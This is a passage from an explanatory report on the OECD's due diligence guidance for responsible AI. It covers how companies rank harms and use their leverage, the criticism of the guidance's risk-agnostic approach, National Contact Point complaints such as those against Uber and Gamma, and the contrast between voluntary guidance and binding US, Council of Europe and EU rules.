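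Counting lost time would not repair the calculation, because it treats an hour on the phone as equal to an hour in prison. If each customer spends 20 minutes on the phone getting a refund, the expected loss is about 8,300 hours, or 347 days. The expected loss from detention is almost the same, 365 days, if the police hold each person for a year. If they release everyone the next morning, the expected loss from the billing error is again far larger. But 20 minutes on the phone is an irritation, however many people share it, while someone imprisoned for a year can lose a job, a home and custody of a child. The company has good reason to put detention first, even when its expected loss is smaller, because the harm is graver and harder to remedy.

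The order could change if the power supplier automatically disconnected customers who did not pay the incorrect bills. Some people might then lose heating or the use of medical equipment in winter, and the billing error would no longer be minor or easy to reverse.

The OECD says that the significance of a harm depends on its severity and likelihood, but gives no formula for combining them. When one risk is severe but unlikely and another is mild but likely, the OECD expects a company to show that it is monitoring both and has a process for responding to whichever it considers more significant at the time. The OECD asks for a credible process, with targets and dates, and says that consulting stakeholders and explaining the criteria will make the ranking more convincing. Once the company has dealt with the most significant harms, it should address the others.

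A formula for ranking risks would have been easier to check, but governments would have had to agree on, for example, how many incorrect bills equal one wrongful detention. Without a formula, two honest companies can rank the same risks differently, and a dishonest one can pick the ranking it wants and justify it afterwards. Publishing the criteria before the results would make that kind of manipulation harder.

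### Too many customers and too little leverage

The developer of a general-purpose model may have thousands of business customers and cannot investigate them all. The OECD recommends that such companies find the general areas where harm is most significant and begin there. The record-matching company might look closely at police forces and border agencies, and send a chain of garden centres only a standard questionnaire.

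The OECD also suggests that companies that depend on many others concentrate on "control points", the relatively few businesses that deal with large numbers of other companies. Examples are chipmakers and developers of foundation models (the large models on which others build products). If a control point does its own due diligence properly, a company need not repeat all of it. This helps a hospital that buys an AI product more than it helps the seller, because a model developer's due diligence does not guarantee that the seller's customers, such as a police force, will use the product carefully.

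A seller's leverage often shrinks after a sale, so the OECD puts particular weight on checks before and at the point of sale, when the seller can still refuse or insist on conditions. Sellers of AI may keep more leverage than sellers of machinery, because many AI systems need updates, customer support or the seller's servers, and the seller can restrict these. But restricting them can also cause harm. If the record-matching company stopped updating the police system, for example, the police might go on using it with errors that the company already knew how to fix. If anyone can download a model, there may be no service to withdraw, and the OECD acknowledges that licence terms could be difficult to enforce.

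A company with too little leverage should try to build more, for example by joining other customers in asking for the same change. Competitors who do this must follow competition law. The OECD advises them to consult the authorities when in doubt and to be open about what they are doing, though openness does not make an unlawful agreement lawful. It particularly encourages small companies to pool resources this way, since few could influence a large supplier alone.

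Ending a relationship is a last resort, for cases where efforts to reduce the harm have failed or seem unworkable, or where the harm is very severe. Even then, if Company Y dropped its data-labelling supplier, the workers might lose their income on top of the harm to their health.

A company sometimes cannot leave a supplier. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips or general-purpose models, so a hospital group whose software depends on one of them may have no alternative. The OECD recommends that such a customer report the problem internally, keep monitoring the supplier and revisit the decision to stay when circumstances change. It adds that the customer may benefit from explaining its reasons publicly. These steps put little pressure on the supplier. The OECD acknowledges that the effects of ending business relationships in AI need more research.

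Local law can create a sharper conflict. For example, a government might order the record-matching company to help police identify everyone who attended a peaceful protest. The OECD Guidelines call obeying domestic law "the first obligation of enterprises", but ask companies in this position to honour international standards as far as they can without breaking that law. The OECD's AI guidance advises companies to state their commitment to human rights and negotiate over it before deployment, and to avoid having their systems used to repress peaceful protest. It also advises them to consider staying out of, or withdrawing from, places where they cannot respect human rights. If the law requires the harmful act, withdrawing may be the only way to both obey the law and respect human rights, and it is much easier before the company has staff and data in the country.

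### The dispute over the "risk-agnostic" approach

The OECD AI guidance explains how companies should look for harms but does not list the harms they should expect to find. The OECD calls this a "risk-agnostic approach" and says it is meant to keep the guidance "evergreen" as understanding of AI risks develops. It also argues that each company should identify its priorities from its own circumstances. A fixed list might encourage companies to check only the items on it.

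The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC), which had supported the project from the outset, criticized the guidance in *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*. TUAC had expected concrete actions on specific risks, which unions could have compared with what companies were doing, and called the result "little more than a collection of broadly available information". It also objected that the OECD had ignored AI's risks to workers and its use against freedom of association, and had left out the role of collective bargaining in regulating AI.

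The OECD does address workers' rights. Its main scenario on contribution is about an employer using AI to dismiss suspected union organisers, its scenario on direct linkage is about the mental health of data workers, and it tells companies to respect the right to join a union. But these passages are brief, and the scenarios mainly explain degrees of involvement. A union representative at the warehouse could use them to argue that Company X shares responsibility. She would find much less on which kinds of monitoring an employer should give up, or what a collective agreement on monitoring should contain.

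OECD Watch also complains that the OECD did not list the wide range of harms or give detailed examples. It still recommends that civil society groups use the guidance, because the OECD applied its six steps to AI and covered matters that many parallel laws and standards miss.

*Manushya's Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (Linis-Dinco, 2026) makes a more fundamental objection on behalf of the Manushya Foundation, a human rights group working in Southeast Asia. Linis-Dinco objects to classifying human rights violations as risks at all, because this puts them alongside business uncertainties that a company can manage or accept. She wants binding law rather than a longer list of risks, and she criticises the OECD for asking companies only to "consider" withdrawing from places where they cannot respect rights.

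Linis-Dinco's worry about vocabulary has some basis, since the OECD recommends setting "risk-tolerance thresholds" and promotes responsible AI as a source of competitive advantage. However, the OECD uses "risk" to mean harm to others, and it expects companies to remedy harm they have caused. She also says that the OECD does not mention data labellers in countries like the Philippines. Its guidance discusses data labelling several times but names no such country. She is right that the guidance excludes mining raw materials and manufacturing hardware components. The OECD refers readers to separate guidance on those, so a company that buys chips still has responsibilities there but needs to look them up elsewhere.

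Wanting to stay up to date is a good reason to avoid a closed list, but a weaker reason to leave out worked examples. The OECD already includes some examples of high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications. *The OECD’s new responsible AI guidance*, a post on the organisation's AI policy website, goes further and describes, in a few paragraphs, low pay and psychological distress among data workers, heavy use of energy and water by data centres, leaks of personal data and deepfakes. The OECD could have developed cases like these in more detail and labelled them as illustrations.

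Business at OECD, which represents companies in the organisation's consultations, does not seem to have published its own statement on the finished guidance. The OECD says it received feedback on the text from Business at OECD, TUAC and OECD Watch, but does not record what each asked for.

The OECD planned to publish more detail online. Australia's National Contact Point reported that the OECD was developing a tool, due in mid-2026, to help companies understand AI risks and compare national frameworks with the guidance. OECD Watch expected the tool to include model cases for particular risks and types of user, and said it would urge the OECD to start with the leading ones.

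## Complaints, laws and the choice between voluntary and binding rules

Ignoring the OECD's guidance is not illegal, but a company that does so can face a public complaint. Any interested person or organisation, from anywhere, may complain to a country's National Contact Point about a company that operates in or from that country. According to the OECD's annual report *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), 52 countries have a National Contact Point, and these offices received 120 complaints in 2025, more than double the previous record of 58. Thirteen of the 2025 complaints concerned the information and communication sector, which includes social media and AI companies.

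National offices can examine a company even if its headquarters are in a country that does not adhere to the OECD Guidelines. The French office examined the fashion retailer Shein, which is headquartered in such a country, and found that it had not observed several provisions of the Guidelines. A Chinese AI developer with operations in France could presumably face the same procedure.

### A complaint from filing to final statement

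On 6 April 2021 the International Alliance of App-Based Transport Workers, a trade union, complained to the Dutch office about Uber. It alleged that the company had not carried out adequate due diligence on drivers' pay, hours and safety, or on its practice of blocking or "deactivating" their accounts. The complaint went through the five steps that all the offices use:

1. **Coordination.** The drivers worked in several countries, so the Dutch office consulted its counterparts in Costa Rica, the United Kingdom and the United States. They agreed that the Dutch would lead, because a Dutch Uber company signs the contracts with drivers in several of the countries concerned.
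2. **Initial assessment.** The office decided in 2022 that the issues deserved further examination.
3. **Good offices.** It offered to help the two sides reach an agreement. Both accepted, but they could not agree on the terms of reference, so mediation never began.
4. **Conclusion.** It published a final statement with findings and recommendations on 21 May 2025.
5. **Follow-up.** It planned to check a year later what Uber had done.

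According to the OECD's case database, the Dutch office found three failings. Uber had not done enough due diligence on the risk that drivers earned less than a living wage, and had not properly involved drivers in decisions that affected them. Its deactivations also fell short on transparency, non-discrimination and access to an effective complaints process, particularly given the risks of algorithmic decisions and the drivers' allegations of racial bias. The office recommended that Uber explain deactivations more openly and give drivers a proper way to contest them.

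Uber's drivers did not have to prove that they were employees. *Due Diligence and the Solo Self-Employed* (van der Neut, 2025) explains that this question was outside the office's mandate and that the OECD Guidelines expect due diligence for workers under any type of contract. This could help data workers who label images for AI companies, many of whom are also contractors.

The case took just over four years, compared with the OECD's indicative timeline of 12 to 14 months and an average of about 29 months for cases concluded in 2025. A driver who lost her account in 2021 would have needed another income long before the final statement.

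### What the offices cannot do

A National Contact Point cannot award damages or order a company into mediation, as van der Neut points out, so even a driver with a strong case depends on Uber's cooperation.

| Cases closed in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| All closed cases | 56 |
| Rejected after initial assessment | 26 |
| Accepted and concluded | 30 |
| Concluded with an agreement | 7 |
| Concluded without an agreement | 23 |
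| Finding that the company had not observed the Guidelines | 7 |

One in eight closed complaints produced an agreement, and another one in eight produced a finding against the company. In about nine of the 23 cases without an agreement, the main reason was that the company declined mediation. Offices accepted 39% of complaints from individuals, the lowest rate for any group, compared with 86% of those from non-governmental organisations. Individuals also filed 71% of the new complaints in 2025. Some offices have asked for training in handling submissions written by AI.

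Privacy International, a campaign group, filed a complaint with the UK office alleging that Gamma International had supplied surveillance software to Bahraini government agencies around the time of the 2011 unrest. Gamma did not answer, and the office could not verify the sale, but it still found Gamma's behaviour inconsistent with the Guidelines. It recommended that Gamma take account of international evidence in its due diligence and cooperate with official remedy processes if customers had misused its products.

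The UK National Contact Point's *Follow up statement after recommendations in complaint from Privacy International against Gamma* (2016) reports that the office emailed Gamma in November 2015 and received no reply. The office concluded that the company had made "no progress (or effort)" and said it regretted this. By then, a data leak had appeared to show communications between Gamma and a Bahraini customer from 2010 to 2012. An authority that could demand documents might have found these communications years earlier.

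A more recent surveillance complaint ended at the initial assessment. Canada's National Contact Point (2025) considered allegations that Genetec, a Montreal company, was selling a security platform through distributors based in Iran. The platform combines video surveillance, access control and automatic number-plate recognition. The two complainant groups argued that Genetec's due diligence should extend to its distributors, because Iranian authorities had a well-documented record of violently suppressing protests.

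The office decided in less than five months that the alleged continuing sales did not warrant further examination. It also declined to offer mediation, according to Justice for Iran, one of the complainants. It recommended that Genetec consider setting out its human rights commitment in a single public document, and Canada's National Contact Point (2026) repeated this recommendation in its follow-up. A clearer policy might be useful, but the complainants could not learn from it who in Iran was using the software.

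A final statement can still have practical effects. Van der Neut lists bad publicity, questions from auditors, pressure to make commitments out of court, and use of the findings in civil lawsuits, where a judge may need help interpreting an open standard such as a duty of care. Some offices (17%) also report companies' involvement in complaints to the officials who decide on export credits and other government support. A surveillance company that relies on embassy introductions to foreign buyers may care more about such a report than about a critical statement on a government website.

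In December 2026, the environmental law group ClientEarth and the organisation Leitmotiv complained to the UN Human Rights Council that OpenAI's emissions strategy threatens fundamental human rights (Woollacott, 2026, *Lawyers challenge OpenAI with complaint to the UN Human Rights Council*). ClientEarth hopes support from UN experts will give it a new tool for court cases against AI companies around the world.

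### Why most improvements to the offices are optional

When governments updated the OECD Guidelines in 2023, they also revised the procedures for National Contact Points, the offices that handle complaints. The revised procedures require some practices, recommend others and leave the rest optional, and OECD Watch uses these categories in its scorecards. For example, an office must assess the issues in a complaint even if one side declines mediation. It is advised, but not required, to promote the Guidelines to civil society every year. Governments may choose whether to publish the office's budget, have independent experts handle complaints, or keep the office out of a ministry that promotes trade and investment.

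The governments that wrote the rules probably didn't require independent experts because they also had to pay for and run the offices. In 2025, 20 of the 52 offices were made up of officials from a single ministry, and only four of outside experts. Requiring independent experts would have forced nearly all the governments to reorganise. They settled for "functional equivalence", which lets offices differ in structure as long as they are equally effective.

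The offices are not yet equally effective. The best-staffed one has the equivalent of seven full-time employees. The worst-staffed has a tenth of one, or about half a day a week, which is hardly enough time to investigate a recommendation algorithm.

The 2023 update requires each office to undergo periodic reviews by its counterparts in other countries, which had been voluntary since 2009. Eight reviews began in 2025. Reviewers can only make recommendations, not enforce them. Eight offices that reported back in 2025 had fully carried out 36 of 68 recommendations, and the OECD found that they struggled with those that called for restructuring or more resources.

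### The case for each approach

Supporters of voluntary guidance argue that it is flexible. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary and general so that organisations of any size or sector can adapt it. A hospital and a games studio face different risks, and a law detailed enough for the hospital might make little sense for the studio. But this flexibility also lets a company adopt the cheap parts, such as a statement of principles, and leave out the expensive ones, such as compensation.

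President Trump replaced Executive Order 14110 with an order titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", in which he described existing AI policies as obstacles to American innovation. This criticism is more plausible for binding rules, such as the minimum practices for federal agencies, than for the State Department's Profile, which no company had to follow.

Voluntary guidance can also bring together countries with different laws, because governments can agree on what a careful company should do even if they cannot agree on a common liability rule. Australia's National Contact Point says the OECD guidance helps companies that operate in several countries by aligning with different national laws and policies.

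By contrast, when the European Commission proposed a due diligence law in 2022, it argued that voluntary action had not produced large-scale improvement. It said an EU-wide law would put competitors on equal terms and prevent a patchwork of national rules. In the call-centre example, a vendor that removed the feature for flagging conversations about unions might lose customers to a rival that kept it. A law that forbade both vendors to sell the feature would remove that risk.

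The other main argument for binding law concerns remedy. OECD Watch acknowledges in its *Annual analysis of community and NGO-led National Contact Point complaints concluded* (2026) that many complaints have contributed to remedy or changed business practices. It still argues that voluntary standards alone do not make companies act responsibly, and that victims need binding regulation to obtain justice.

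According to GCHRAGD's *Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025), a UN working group on business and human rights says that people harmed by AI face opaque complaint systems and legal barriers. The group calls for stronger enforcement, including shifting the burden of proof to AI providers. This shift would matter greatly to a worker whom an algorithm had marked for dismissal, because she cannot inspect the model, the training data or the records of its decisions, while the provider may have all of them.

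These arguments are compatible, because a government can enact a short list of binding duties and leave the methods to guidance. The EU set out to do roughly this.

### The United States: voluntary guidance with less official support

The Profile never imposed any duties on companies, so President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 did not release them from any. But now that the order is revoked and the Profile is archived, an employee who wants her company to follow the Profile can no longer call it current US policy.

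The NIST framework remains in use, but NIST is preparing a revised version. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The revision could also affect the Profile, because the State Department attached its actions to numbered items in the 2023 text. One of these items, Map 1.2, calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. If NIST rewrites or renumbers such items, readers of the Profile will have to match its actions to the new text themselves.

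The US National Contact Point is also still in place. It received 16% of all complaints from 2023 to 2025, the largest share of any office, and had the equivalent of two to three full-time staff in 2025.

According to Global NAPs' *USA*, the government said in 2024 that it intended to update the office's rules to reflect the new Guidelines. The OECD procedures require the office to assess complaints when a party declines mediation, but OECD Watch gives it only partial credit for doing so. A company that expects the office to drop the issues after it declines mediation has less reason to take part. This matters for AI because many large AI developers are American.

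### The Council of Europe convention: a treaty with a choice inside it

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The Council describes it as the first binding international treaty of its kind. Governments that join must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, each government may either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks.

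According to press accounts of the negotiations, the United States led the push for this choice. It had wanted the treaty to cover private companies only where a government opted in. The compromise requires governments to address the private sector but lets them decide how much to demand of it. If a government regarded voluntary guidance as an appropriate measure, companies would have no binding duty even though the treaty itself is binding.

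The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records how three parties chose to address private companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them. The EU will do so through its AI Act and other EU law. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures, which it did not specify.

Twenty countries and the EU have signed the convention, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Albania signed most recently, in June 2026. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. According to the Council of Europe, the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from its own member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five.

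### The European Union: a binding law for very large companies

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires companies to look for and address harm to human rights and the environment. The version adopted in 2024 was to cover EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. In February 2025 the European Commission, which had originally argued for the law, proposed to simplify it in a package called Omnibus I. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) explains that one purpose was to stop large companies from passing their obligations down to small suppliers.

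| | Final rules |
|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in net turnover |
| Non-EU companies covered | More than €1.5 billion in net turnover within the EU |
| Amendments in force | 18 March 2026 |
| Deadline for national laws | 26 July 2028 |
| Companies must comply | From 26 July 2029 |
| Highest fine a country must provide for | 3% of worldwide net turnover |
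| Civil liability | National law; no common EU rule |

DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* gives the thresholds, and Morrison Foerster's *EU Sustainability Omnibus I* gives the compliance dates. Separate thresholds apply to some franchising and licensing businesses.

The change to liability weakens the argument that the directive guarantees remedy. The 2024 version had a common rule that let victims sue a company that failed in its due diligence. Omnibus I deleted that rule, so victims' chances will depend on each country's law. If national law makes the company liable, victims must still be able to obtain full compensation. A regulator's fine is more certain, but it would not compensate them.

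The directive also does not cover customers' use of AI. It covers a company's own operations, its suppliers, and the businesses that distribute, transport or store products for it. The skin-cancer company in the OECD's example, if it were large enough, would have to consider the workers who labelled its images. A large vendor of monitoring software would have no duty under the directive to check whether employers used the software against union members. The vendor should make this kind of check under the OECD Guidelines, but those are voluntary.

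The Business and Human Rights Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records, calls Omnibus I a "massive rollback" but still considers the directive a landmark for corporate accountability. Both judgements are reasonable, because very large companies will have a new legal duty while the typical AI start-up will have none.

The EU's AI Act fills part of the gap for organizations that use AI. It requires some of them to assess how certain high-risk systems could affect fundamental rights before first using those systems. The requirement covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance.

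### Evidence from companies

There is little evidence on whether companies act on the recommendations of National Contact Points. In 2025 these offices reported following up on recommendations in six cases, although 16 of the cases they had concluded in 2024 called for follow-up. The company had carried out every recommendation in two of the six cases and none in another two, and the office drew no conclusion in the remaining two. Six cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, and they may not be typical.

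Some disputes are settled only years after a finding. In January 2022 the UK office found that Bonsucro, which certifies sugar producers, had failed to do proper due diligence on a member accused of abuses in Cambodia. The two sides resumed talks in January 2025 and later reached an agreement. The office's statement may have helped, but they negotiated outside its procedure, so it is hard to know how much.

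The binding EU directive has produced no results yet because companies do not have to comply until 2029. Data protection law allows a closer comparison, since Dutch authorities examined Uber's deactivations under both voluntary and binding rules. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection regulator CNIL, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for blocking drivers without any human involvement. The Dutch regulator objected to temporary blocks for suspected fraud and to temporary and permanent blocks for low customer ratings.

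Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations and calls the fine disproportionate. In a report carried by Euronext, the company said blocks for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that in 2021 it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings.

Unlike the National Contact Point, the regulator could impose a penalty, but it was no quicker. The fine came about six years after the French complaint behind it, which was made in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. It does not compensate them, so any driver who wants to recover lost earnings must claim separately. The National Contact Point, however, dealt with pay and consultation as well as automated decisions, and it considered drivers in countries such as Costa Rica and Nigeria, where EU data protection law may offer little help.
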